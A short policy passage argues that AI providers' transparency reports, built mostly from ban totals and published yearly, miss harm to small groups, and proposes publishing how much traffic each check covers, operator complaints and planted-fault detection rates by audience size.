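These reports are a poor way to find harm to a few people because they consist mostly of totals. If Anthropic had caught the fake helpdesk in the first half of 2026, the helpdesk's account would have been one of 11.4 million banned, and the report would have looked the same without it. Annual reports are also slow, since someone harmed in January would wait at least eleven months for the reporting period to end.

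Providers could make the reports more useful by describing their checks as well as their enforcement. For each check, they could publish the share of traffic it covers, the number of products from which nobody has read any answers, and the number of complaints that operators have passed on. They could also plant faults to test their checks and publish the results by audience size. If a provider's staff found 95% of the planted faults that affected 10,000 users but only 5% of those that affected 40, a regulator would have good reason to ask for the logs.
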